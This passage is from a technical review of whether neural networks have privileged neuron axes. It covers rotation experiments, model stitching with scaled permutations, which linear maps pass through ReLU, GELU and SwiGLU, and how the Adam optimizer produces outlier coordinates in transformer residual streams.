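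### Whether rotation makes units less interpretable

A network can depend on its axes without having neurons that people can interpret. Godfrey and colleagues studied interpretability separately with network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each channel, the method marks the image regions where the activation is in the channel's top 0.5% and compares them with regions hand-labelled for concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. The channel counts as a detector of a concept if the marked and labelled regions overlap on more than 4% of the total area the two cover.

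The researchers rotated the channels gradually, from the original axes to a fully random orthogonal basis, and repeated the count along the way. They did this for three networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | ReLU after the addition at the end of a block | Share of interpretable units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
| ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU | no | stays about the same |
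| ConvNeXt, a later CNN design | no | rises |

The contrast between the two ResNet-50s fits the theory well. When a ReLU acts on the block's output, the neuron axes are more interpretable than random directions. Without the ReLU, this advantage disappears, although the modified network still trained well, reaching 76.1% accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues take the result to justify studying individual neurons, but only in layers with suitable activation functions.

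There are two reasons for caution. First, the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in every basis, which left less room for a decline. Second, rotation should make no difference in a layer without special axes, yet the share of interpretable units rose in ConvNeXt. It also tended to rise at a convolution inside the residual blocks of the modified ResNet-50. Those neuron axes were evidently less interpretable than random directions, and the theory does not explain why.

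In recent work on language models, de Varda and colleagues rotated the coordinates of the residual stream in the same gradual way and measured how well the best single coordinate predicted linguistic features, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or how emotional a word was. On average, the correlations declined with rotation for all five groups of features, although no activation function acts directly on the residual stream. A layer's axes can therefore carry some interpretable content without an elementwise activation function acting directly on that layer. Dissection may miss this effect because it counts only units above a threshold, while a correlation can register small changes.

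*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) offers a different kind of evidence for MLP neurons, where an activation function does act. A transcoder is a sparse approximation of an MLP layer, trained to be easier to interpret, and its features can use any directions. Across 13 open-source transcoders, a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers closely matched individual MLP neurons in both input and output weights. Features that didn't match neurons varied more between training runs.

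This suggests that the neuron basis is useful for describing these layers, even for a method that is free to choose another basis. But some matching is expected because each MLP neuron applies its nonlinearity along one input direction, and a transcoder trained to imitate the layer benefits from using the same direction. The matches alone therefore do not show that the neurons have simple meanings.

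### Changing the nonlinearity instead of the activations

Since 2025, several researchers have instead changed which directions the nonlinearity privileges. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small autoencoders whose activation functions acted along directions other than the neuron axes. One autoencoder had 48 such directions in a layer of 24 neurons. Bird avoided Adam and normalization, which might have favoured the neuron axes, and used initial weights that favoured no direction.

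After training, the activations clustered around the new directions or their opposites and showed no alignment with the neuron axes. The clusters were absent before training. The layer Bird examined had no activation function directly before it, so the clusters had to come from the learned weights. This is good evidence that an activation function can cause representations to line up with its axes, at least in small networks.

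A follow-up removed the special directions altogether. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025), one set of autoencoders used the ordinary elementwise tanh, and the other used

$$f(z) = \tanh(\lVert z \rVert)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert},$$

which changes the length of a vector but never its direction. The two functions agree along every neuron axis and differ elsewhere. For $z = (1, 1)$, the elementwise version gives about $(0.76, 0.76)$ and the other about $(0.63, 0.63)$. Representations tended to form discrete clusters with the elementwise version and to stay continuous with the other. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to larger reconstruction errors.

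This second function satisfies $f(Qz) = Qf(z)$ for every orthogonal $Q$, so the next layer's weights could exactly undo any rotation, even one applied before the nonlinearity. That would make it a useful control in a rotate-and-retrain experiment. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses the same property to simplify a trained network. The singular value decomposition writes a layer's weight matrix as a rotation, a diagonal matrix and another rotation. The neighbouring layers absorb both rotations through the nonlinearities, so the network still computes the same function, but each neuron in the simplified layer connects to only one other.

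With a ReLU, that simplification is impossible in general. Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, faced the same obstacle when they wanted to rotate a network's activations to concentrate most of the signal in a few coordinates, then delete the others. They solved it by dividing each layer's activation space into two parts and rescaling each part by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the two parts. Rotations then pass through the rescaling only if they don't mix the two parts.

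On CIFAR-10, their version of VGG-16, a standard CNN, was 4.52% less accurate than a ReLU version. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of removing privileged neuron axes, because they also changed the pooling, normalization and optimizer, and did not tune the starting weights. The rotations did help with pruning. Without retraining, they could remove about 70% of the network's parameters before accuracy became unreliable, compared with about 30% when they pruned along the original axes.

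Ning and Rangaraju used two parts because a function that only rescales the whole vector wastes width. Its output always lies on the same line through the origin as its input. If a layer without constants receives 10 numbers and has 1,000 neurons, the pre-activations and the rescaled activations both span at most 10 dimensions, and the other 990 add nothing. An elementwise ReLU can make the activations span many more dimensions by treating the neuron axes differently from all other directions.

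## Stitching with permutations and scaling

Permutations with positive scaling are the only invertible linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU. A stitch restricted to these maps can match neurons that two networks share, even if their order and scale differ, but it cannot mix neurons. Its penalty can therefore depend on the sender's axes, unlike the penalty of an affine or orthogonal stitch.

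The invariance proof for affine stitches pairs every stitch $M$ with $MQ^{-1}$, which cancels a rotation $Q$ of the sender. This pairing fails when stitches must be scaled permutations, because if $S$ is a scaled permutation and $Q$ mixes neurons, $SQ^{-1}$ is not a scaled permutation. For example, the 53-degree rotation used earlier turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 3)$, which swapping the coordinates would undo. But it also turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$, and reordering the coordinates and scaling them by positive factors cannot make either one zero.

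Godfrey and colleagues prove that if the receiver is a copy of the sender with its hidden neurons reordered and rescaled, and its later weights adjusted to compensate, then some scaled permutation stitches the two with no penalty.

### Fitting a permutation by gradient descent

Trying every ordering is out of the question, since 64 channels have about $10^{89}$ of them. Godfrey and colleagues write the stitch as $PD$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ rescales the channels and $P$ then reorders them. During training, they let $P$ be any doubly stochastic matrix, which means that its entries are never negative and every row and column sums to 1. For example,

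$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

is a blend of 70% "keep the order" and 30% "swap". These blends form a continuous set with the permutations at its corners, so gradient descent can move through it.

A gradient step usually moves the matrix out of this set. To bring it back, the researchers set negative entries to zero and then divide the columns and the rows by their sums in turn, 16 times. They also set any negative scale factor to zero. An extra term in the loss rewards matrices with a large norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), because permutations have the largest norm in the set. The blend above has a norm of 1.08, while a $2 \times 2$ permutation has a norm of 1.41. Training lasts 20 passes through the data, and the scale factors stay at 1 for the first 10 so that the ordering starts training first.

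The trained $P$ may still mix neurons, so it doesn't test one-to-one matching. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, replaces it with the permutation that keeps the largest total weight. In the example, this is the original order, which keeps 1.4 out of 2. The receiver's batch normalization layers still hold averages from before the rounding, so the researchers adapt them to the stitch by running the training data through the model once more without changing any weights. The receiver's weights stay frozen throughout.

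Rounding can reduce accuracy. If a receiver neuron works best with a 51:49 mixture of two sender neurons, the final stitch has to drop one of them. The search may also miss the best ordering, though two checks make this less of a concern. A different relaxation, SoftSort, gave comparable results but took more than ten times as long, and choosing the weight of the norm term by cross-validation hardly changed the penalties.

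### Results on convolutional networks

The main experiment used 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs, with an average accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10, and cut them after each ReLU. With an unrestricted matrix, the penalty was close to zero. With scaled permutations, it was less than about 10 points at every cut except one, which must be the third ReLU because the penalty rose up to that point and fell at the last. A stitch that reduced the network to guessing, which gives 10% accuracy, would have lost about 81 points.

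Godfrey and colleagues conclude that reordering and rescaling explain a substantial part of the difference between separately trained networks, although the neurons are not simply permuted copies. Both claims seem right for the Myrtle CNN. A search over orderings probably could not come within 10 points if the two networks' axes were unrelated. The remaining gap is less informative because it includes losses from the search and the rounding.

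To check that the result did not depend only on the number of parameters, they also trained low-rank stitches. A rank-1 matrix between 64-channel layers has 127 free parameters, compared with 64 scale factors for a scaled permutation, yet its penalties were significantly higher. This comparison is weak because a scaled permutation keeps all the information in the sender's 64 channels, while a rank-1 stitch reduces them to a single number at each position.

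The results also differed in ResNet-20, where the models averaged 89.9%. Scaled permutations beat rank-1 stitches, and sometimes rank-2 stitches, at the cuts between residual blocks, but did worse than every alternative inside the blocks. The early layers of this network have only 16 channels, so a low-rank matrix keeps a larger share of their signal. The skip path also raises the penalty for stitching inside a block, because it bypasses the stitch. Penalties in ResNet-20 were much higher than in the Myrtle CNN, especially in later layers, but were generally lower in the wider ResNet-18.

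Stitches trained with an L1 penalty are a fairer comparison, because the penalty produces sparse matrices without forcing a one-to-one pairing. Godfrey and colleagues trained such stitches on the Myrtle CNNs and compared accuracy at different levels of sparsity. Scaled permutations lost little accuracy for how sparse they were. At the last cut, one L1 stitch had almost the same sparsity and accuracy loss as the scaled permutation. These results are more favourable to neuron matching than the earlier L1 experiment on Tiny-10, though neither experiment included a rotated sender.

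They also trained ResNet-20s with LeakyReLU activations of different slopes. Slope 1 is the only one that leaves the activation's input unchanged, so nothing in the architecture then favors shared axes across separately trained networks, and stitching with scaled permutations should work less well. The penalties were indeed similar for the slopes below 1 and different at 1. With small slopes, the penalty was lowest at the last two cuts, but at slope 1 it stayed about the same throughout the network.

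Godfrey and colleagues themselves find these results difficult to interpret, because the networks became much less accurate at high slopes:

| Slope | Accuracy of the original networks | Most a stitch could lose before reaching 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 89.3% | 79.3 points |
| 0.1 | 89.4% | 79.4 points |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 76.6 points |
| 0.9 | 73.0% | 63.0 points |
| 1.0 | 41.8% | 31.8 points |

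A penalty of 20 points would be moderate for the first network but would remove most of what the last one had learned. There is also no reason to expect an abrupt change at a slope of exactly 1. Although a map either belongs to the intertwiner group or does not, a LeakyReLU with slope 0.99 is so close to the identity that a rotation would do little harm. The networks with slope 0.9 already showed a weaker form of the flat pattern, which fits a gradual change.

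### Why a high penalty is ambiguous

If a scaled-permutation stitch succeeds, each neuron the receiver relies on has a counterpart in the sender that is close enough for the receiver to work, which supports axis convergence. A failed stitch does not show that the axes are unprivileged, even if the search found the best ordering, because both networks may have privileged axes but use different neurons.

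A small example makes this precise. For a number $x$ as input, suppose that the sender's activations at the cut are $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ and the receiver's are $(|x|, \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. Two-layer ReLU networks can produce both. Each has a first layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The sender's second layer passes these on unchanged, while the receiver's adds them for its first neuron, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$, and copies $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for its second. The final ReLU changes nothing, because none of these values is negative. Then

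$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} |x| \\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x = 2$, the matrix turns $(2, 0)$ into $(2, 2)$, and for $x = -3$ it turns $(0, 3)$ into $(3, 0)$. An affine stitch therefore has no penalty. No scaled permutation works, because $|x|$ is positive for both signs of $x$, while each sender neuron is zero for one sign. Yet both layers apply a ReLU to each neuron separately, so both have a privileged basis in the architectural sense.

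One-to-one matching can also fail when two networks share every axis. Suppose one network has neurons $(a, a, b)$ and another has $(a, b, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated functions of the input. The networks contain the same two kinds of neuron but in different numbers, so any one-to-one pairing must match an $a$ with a $b$.

### Rotating the sender as a control

The size of a penalty also needs a comparison. With $P$ and $P_Q$ now standing for the best scaled-permutation penalties before and after rotating the sender, the rotation control measures

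$$\mathbb{E}_Q[P_Q] - P,$$

averaged over several random rotations, with a newly fitted stitch for each. A positive difference means that the neuron axes match the receiver better than arbitrary axes do. The rotated copies contain the same information as the original, and their stitches have the same number of parameters, so this comparison avoids the weakness of the rank-1 baseline. A useful check on the fitting procedure is to apply a random scaled permutation to the sender instead. The best penalty cannot change in that case, so any measured change comes from the search.

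This control can mislead when the cut is directly after a ReLU. The original activations are never negative, but a rotated copy usually has many negative values. A stitch with only positive factors cannot change their signs, and the receiver's frozen weights were trained only on non-negative inputs. The penalty can therefore rise after a rotation even if the original neurons match the receiver's no better than rotated ones do.

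The example with $|x|$ shows how misleading this can be. Here $x$ is 1 or $-1$ equally often, and we fit the stitch by direct matching. The table gives the squared error, summed over the two receiver neurons and averaged over the inputs.

| Scale factors allowed | Original sender | Average over random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| positive only | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| positive or negative | 0.50 | 0.39 |

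The original sender has an exact counterpart for the receiver's second neuron, but the only neuron left to match $|x|$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is off by 1 on half the inputs. With positive factors, the original axes appear much better than rotated ones. Allowing negative factors reverses this advantage, so it came entirely from the sign restriction. A reader who saw only the first row of the table might have inferred that the axes were shared. Real layers have far more than two neurons and may behave differently.

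One remedy is to let the stitch multiply each neuron's activation by a positive or negative factor and add a constant, for both the original and the rotated sender. Another is to cut the network before the ReLU, where activations already take both signs. Godfrey and colleagues compared scaled permutations with other kinds of stitch but did not compare original senders with rotated ones, so their experiment does not measure how much the original axes helped.

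### Matching neurons directly

Researchers have used the rotation control more often without a stitch, by correlating neurons across networks. *Soft Matching Distance* does this for networks of any width. For centred activations scaled to unit length, $x_i^{\top}y_j$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of one network and neuron $j$ of the other, and the score is

$$s(X, Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^{\top} y_j.$$

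The entries of $P$ are non-negative, and its rows each sum to $1/N_x$ and its columns to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of neurons in the two layers. Each neuron therefore has a fixed total weight to divide among its partners. When $N_x = N_y$, the best $P$ is a one-to-one pairing, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs.

A simpler score matches each neuron with its best partner, even if other neurons have the same one. It gives the layers $(a, a, b)$ and $(a, b, b)$ a perfect 1, while soft matching gives them 2/3. Extra copies of a neuron don't lower the simpler score, but it also makes a very wide layer look similar to almost anything, because a wide layer is likely to contain a good partner for each neuron in the other layer.

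In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams compared early and late layers of convolutional networks. They gradually rotated one network's activations from the original axes to a random basis, and the score fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened for ResNet-20s that differed only in their random seed, for a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

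They also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear regression from the networks' activations ranked the models similarly in all three visual pathways of the brain. Soft matching, a stricter comparison, showed differences that the flexible linear map had hidden. Convolutional networks matched the pathway associated with object recognition better than transformers did, and all the models matched this pathway better than the other two. However, each measurement in a brain scan pools the activity of many cells, so these matches are not between individual neurons.

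*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question in both kinds of network, and the full study followed in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, the study found that the original axes of vision networks, hearing networks and the sensory cortex align better across systems than randomly rotated axes do. It also found that the original axes align nearly as well as any rotation could. This is a much stronger match than the partial one in language models described earlier.

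### Why the match does not improve with width

Untrained networks can also produce a positive rotation control, so the result does not by itself show that training led the networks to the same neurons. If two untrained layers have many ReLU neurons that read only a few underlying variables, their independent weights cover nearly every direction, and each neuron has a close counterpart in the other layer. After a rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of many ReLUs and generally resembles a single ReLU less closely. Stitching would therefore work better in the original axes. Repeating the control on untrained networks would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture.

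This may help to explain why untrained networks usually matched better than trained ones in the width experiment of Brown and colleagues. Their measure, the permutation correlation, pairs neurons one to one to maximize the total covariance. It would be close to 1 if two networks had the same neurons in a different order. In theory, two networks must match at infinite width, because random differences between their starting weights average out. The correlations were nearly constant across widths, which shows that even the widest networks were far from that limit.

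The result was surprising because linear mode connectivity, another measure, had suggested that wide networks do converge. To measure it, researchers reorder the neurons of one network to match the other, average the two networks' weights in different proportions, and evaluate the resulting networks. Earlier studies had found that for wide networks on CIFAR-10, the averaged networks had an error less than 2 percentage points higher than the originals.

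Brown and colleagues give good reasons to think this improvement comes from something other than matching neurons. The averaged networks also improved with width when the neurons weren't reordered. Averaging a trained network with a random one with the same weight norms also did less damage in wider networks. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise better, whether or not it comes from another trained network.

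The same could happen in stitching. A wide receiver that tolerates noise might still perform well with poorly matched neurons. The scaled-permutation penalty would then fall with width even though the axes were no better aligned. A rotated sender of the same width would be the right comparison, since it would also benefit from the receiver's tolerance.

### Stitching without a stitch

The strictest stitch in this family is the identity, which passes the sender's activations to the receiver unchanged. Each sender neuron must then play the same role as the receiver neuron with the same index, so separately trained networks normally fail this test.

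Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second network and froze them, then trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. In ConvNeXt models on CIFAR-10, sharing two blocks was enough to lower the identity stitching error and significantly raise the permutation correlation. Sharing early blocks also raised the permutation correlation in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The method is simple and takes little extra compute, and it could help researchers compare neurons between training runs or combine parts of different networks.

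The improvement shows that the networks share coordinates, but not that those coordinates are privileged. If we rotate the sender's activations at the cut and adjust the receiver's next weights to compensate, the result does not change. Two networks that share a rotated basis therefore do as well at identity stitching as two that share the neuron basis.

ConvNeXt's skip connections carry the output of the shared blocks forward, and no activation function acts on the sum at the end of a block. The later blocks can therefore inherit coordinates from the shared ones because both networks receive the same signal. Unlike affine stitching, scaled-permutation stitching is generally affected by rotating both networks together, because the rotation changes which neurons it can pair.

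### Why single neurons could converge

*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, proves that, under certain conditions, an affine match between networks forces their individual neurons to match. The main theorem assumes that an affine map relates the two networks' pre-activations at each of two consecutive layers, and that neither map loses information. It also requires the ReLU to have an effect. A neuron counts as "used" if its pre-activation crosses zero on the data and its output has a nonzero weight in the next layer.

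The proof uses the change in slope that a ReLU creates at zero. Let $z_j$ be the pre-activation of a used neuron in the first network. Where $z_j$ crosses zero, the neuron switches on or off, and the next layer's pre-activations change slope. An affine map that loses no information preserves this change, so the second network's next layer must change slope at the same inputs. That happens only where one of the second network's own pre-activations crosses zero. By assumption, that pre-activation is an affine function of the first network's pre-activations. It must be zero wherever $z_j$ is zero, so it must be a multiple of $z_j$. The two neurons therefore match up to a scale factor.

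This does not quite guarantee that a scaled-permutation stitch will succeed, because the theorem allows the factor to be negative. Neurons with pre-activations $z$ and $-z$ bend at the same place, but after the ReLU each outputs zero wherever the other is positive.

The theorem does not apply to the networks in the $|x|$ example because their second-layer pre-activations never go below zero. The ReLU has no effect on them, so none of these neurons is used. Even if the ReLU had an effect, the neurons might not match. Suppose the sender's pre-activations were $(x, -x)$ and the receiver's were $(|x|, x)$. The outputs after the ReLU would be the same as in the original example, and the sender's neurons would now be used. But no affine map turns $(x, -x)$ into $(|x|, x)$, so the theorem would still not apply. It requires an affine stitch before the ReLU as well as after it.

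When the conditions hold, the theorem gives a lower bound on the share of matching neurons:

$$\text{share of the first network's neurons that match} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of used neurons with which the architecture can solve the task to the required loss. If a task needs 48 used neurons, at least 75% of a 64-neuron layer must match. In a layer of 2,048 neurons the guarantee falls to about 2%. This makes the theory compatible with the flat permutation correlations in very wide networks, since it promises little about layers with many neurons to spare.

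A further theorem shows that an affine match at the final layer alone implies that the earlier layers also match, neuron by neuron. It applies to networks without redundant neurons, apart from an exceptional set of weights with zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. The restriction to minimal solutions is important because practical networks usually have more neurons than they need. Training could also favour the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to test the assumptions that trained networks are minimal and that they avoid these weights.

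In one experiment with AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds, linear maps predicted one network's activations from the other's fairly well before each ReLU but much less well after it. If the neurons matched up to order and positive scale, the ReLU would preserve the match and the two fits would be about equally good. The drop suggests that the map between the pre-activations mixes neurons, although a ReLU might also magnify small mismatches. Neither fit alone depends on the choice of axes, but the comparison between them can, because the ReLU acts in between.

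## What stitching can show about transformers

Researchers can cut a transformer at the residual stream or at the hidden layer of an MLP block. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so the architecture gives none of its axes a special role. In the MLP hidden layer, a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which privileges the neuron axes. The vision-transformer and text-model stitches described so far cut between blocks or after the last one, so they are all in the residual stream.

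### Rotating the residual stream

Let $r$ be one token's vector in the stream. In most current language models, an attention or MLP sub-layer updates it as

$$r \;\to\; r + W_{\text{out}}\,F\big(W_{\text{in}}\,N(r)\big).$$

The normalization $N$ rescales the vector to a fixed length, $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the normalized vector, $F$ performs the sub-layer's main computation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result back. In attention, that computation includes combining information from several tokens.

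The usual normalization, RMSNorm, divides $r$ by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. The gains depend on the axes, but they form a diagonal matrix $D$ applied just before $W_{\text{in}}$, so we can replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}D$ and drop the gains. The remaining step, $N$, only rescales the vector according to its length. A rotation $R$ doesn't change that length, so $N(Rr) = RN(r)$.

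We can now rotate the stream of the whole model. Multiply the token embeddings and every $W_{\text{out}}$ by $R$, and replace every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$, including the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Each sub-layer then computes

$$W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}N(Rr) = W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}R\,N(r) = W_{\text{in}}N(r).$$

$F$ gets the same input as before, and the model gives the same output for every text.

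LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction $(1, \dots, 1)$. Because the subtraction is linear, we can build it into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm and the same argument applies.

An orthogonal stitch $M$ in the residual stream can be absorbed into the receiver's later layers in the same way. If those layers read with $W_{\text{in}}M$ and write with $M^{\top}W_{\text{out}}$, they process the sender's $r$ exactly as they would have processed $Mr$. The stitched model therefore has the architecture of an ordinary transformer, because a transformer's skip path has no activation function. This fails in most ResNet blocks, where a ReLU acts on the skip path.

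A general affine stitch cannot be merged exactly into the receiver's weights, because it changes lengths by different amounts in different directions. Let $M$ double the first of two coordinates. It turns $(3, 1)$ into $(6, 1)$, which is 1.92 times as long, and $(1, 3)$ into $(2, 3)$, which is 1.14 times as long. If we delete the stitch and have the receiver use $W_{\text{in}}M$, the normalization divides by the length before the stitch instead of the length after it. The result is too large by a factor of 1.92 for the first vector and 1.14 for the second, and no fixed rescaling of the weights can correct both. Ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the only matrices that pass through RMSNorm are rotations and reflections multiplied by a single scale.

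Either way, the earlier invariance proof still applies, so the affine penalty gives no information about the axes. A better stitch couldn't reveal an architecturally privileged basis either, because the residual stream doesn't have one. A permutation stitch there could show that two models have come to share their axes, but training would have to be the cause.

### What language-model stitches have measured

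According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), Chen, Merullo and colleagues stitched language models of different sizes in 2025 by learning affine maps between the models' residual streams. They used these maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Starting the larger model's autoencoder from a small model's dictionary saved substantial computation.

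The freedom of the affine map is useful here because the dictionary's directions need not follow the coordinates. The result is evidence that the two models represent some of the same information in linearly related ways, but an affine stitch is not evidence that they share axes.

Smith and colleagues found that a stitch can succeed by moving each class's cluster to the right place. This problem may affect language models less than image classifiers. With 512 dimensions, an affine map can move at most 513 clusters to arbitrary places, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. This limit protects language models only partly, because a few hundred common tokens make up a large part of ordinary text.

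### Which maps pass through an MLP

In an MLP with one activation function per neuron, the intertwiner groups given earlier apply directly: scaled permutations for a ReLU and plain permutations for a GELU. Many current language models instead use a gated design called SwiGLU. It multiplies its input by two matrices, one giving a gate value $g_i$ for each neuron and the other an "up" value $u_i$. The neuron's activation is

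$$h_i = s(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad s(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The function $s$, called SiLU, is close to zero when $t$ is very negative and close to $t$ when $t$ is large. A third matrix, the down projection, then writes $h$ to the residual stream.

Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ acts on the gate values and another, $C$, on the up values. The down projection can compensate if some invertible $B$ satisfies

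$$s(Ag) \odot (Cu) = B\,\big(s(g) \odot u\big) \quad \text{for all } g \text{ and } u,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Both sides are linear in $u$, so the coefficients of $u_j$ in output $i$ must agree:

$$s\big((Ag)_i\big)\,c_{ij} = b_{ij}\,s(g_j).$$

Because $C$ is invertible, each row $i$ of $C$ has a nonzero entry $c_{ij}$. For that $j$, the only gate value on the right-hand side is $g_j$, so the same must be true on the left. Row $i$ of $A$ therefore has its only nonzero entry in column $j$. No other column can meet this condition, so row $i$ of $C$ also has its only nonzero entry in column $j$. The gate and up values must undergo the same reordering.

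The remaining step is to find which factors are allowed. If $A$ multiplies a gate value by $a$, we need $s(at) = k\,s(t)$ for some constant $k$ and every $t$. For large $t$, this requires $a$ to be positive and $k$ to equal $a$. The equation then reduces to $e^{-at} = e^{-t}$, so $a = 1$. The factor on the up value can be any nonzero number. Mixing gate values with up values adds no further maps, because the left-hand side would no longer be linear in $u$.

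| Place in the transformer | What acts there | Maps that nearby weights can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | RMSNorm, with gains merged into the next weights | orthogonal maps, with one overall scale |
| Value vectors in an attention head | weighted sums over tokens | any invertible matrix |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | ReLU on each neuron | reordering, with positive factors |
| MLP neurons with GELU | GELU on each neuron | reordering only |
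| MLP neurons with SwiGLU | product of gate and up value | reordering, with positive or negative factors |

The value vectors allow so much freedom in the choice of basis because applying a matrix to each vector and then taking a weighted sum gives the same result as taking the sum first and then applying the matrix. The term "neuron" therefore has no architectural meaning inside an attention head, although software stores those vectors as lists of coordinates too.

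The negative factors matter in practice. Reversing the signs of a SwiGLU neuron's up weights and of its column in the down projection leaves the model's function unchanged. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the opposite of its output vector. A separately trained model could contain the same neuron with the signs reversed. A stitch limited to positive factors, which is right for ReLU networks, would fail to match the two neurons.

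### Outlier coordinates and the optimizer

The residual stream has no privileged basis, yet its coordinates are far from interchangeable in trained models. Elhage and colleagues investigated this in 2023 after Tim Dettmers reported values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. They counted any value above 6 or below -6 as an outlier, and found the same pattern at other thresholds.

They expected a kurtosis of 3 without special axes because, in high dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, and scaling and adding such vectors gives normal values again. Much higher values therefore reveal special axes. But a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out, because features with normally distributed strengths would give 3 even if they followed the axes.

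Elhage and colleagues tested several possible causes of the heavy tails. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that didn't subtract the mean and used one gain for all coordinates, and the tails became, if anything, heavier. They also tested limited numerical precision, since adding large and small numbers in one coordinate loses digits. Rotating the whole trained model changed the loss much less than a new random seed does.

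The two models they trained with built-in rotations helped locate the cause. One used the same rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream, while the other used a different rotation each time. In both, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the model with a single rotation, heavy tails reappeared when activations were rotated out of the stream into the coordinates the layers worked in. With separate rotations, only slight tails remained. The outliers evidently develop in the coordinates of the weights, and mainly when all the layers share those coordinates.

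This pointed to Adam, because it rescales the update to each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For a gradient of $(3, 1)$, Adam's first step is proportional to $(1, 1)$. After the 53-degree rotation used earlier, the gradient is $(1, 3)$ and the step is still proportional to $(1, 1)$, whereas rotating the original step would have made it proportional to $(-0.2, 1.4)$. Training in rotated coordinates therefore leads to a different model, which does not happen with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

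The explanation is supported by a direct comparison in which researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD it stayed near 0, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes outliers in a small model, but it doesn't show whether Adam also causes separately trained models to share axes, which is a different property.

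If the architecture, the distribution of starting weights and the optimizer all treat every rotation of the residual stream alike, then each trained model is exactly as likely as any rotated copy of it, and two separate runs cannot agree on axes more often than chance. Agreement above chance would therefore mean that at least one of the three favors particular axes. Possible causes include Adam and the per-dimension gains in the normalization layers.

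An affine stitching penalty would not detect any of this, because a model with enormous outliers has the same best penalty as its rotated copy without them. A permutation stitch could only show that another model has matching outlier coordinates, not whether a model depends on them. The rotation experiments already establish that a transformer can work without them.

### Do separately trained models share residual axes?

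Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the coordinate axes of different models align. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed only in their random seeds, and concluded that the coordinates of two copies differ by a uniformly random rotation. Pythia-70m is a six-layer language model with 512 coordinates in its residual stream. De Varda and colleagues compared 12 models from six families and found their axes partially aligned.

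McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed's activations and applied it to the other seeds. He measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven places tested in the residual stream. Applying a Procrustes rotation to each other seed's activations first raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

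McCann presents this as a sharper version of Chen and colleagues' result, with an orthogonal map in place of an affine one. The Procrustes method can return only orthogonal maps, so the high scores show that a rotation is enough for good reconstruction, but not that the relation is exactly orthogonal.

Good reconstruction is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a much smaller transformer that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation could therefore produce high scores just by aligning the covariances of two models. A better measure is whether the same dictionary entries respond to the same tokens in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and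 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. This suggests that the models share a good deal of their geometry, but not all of it.

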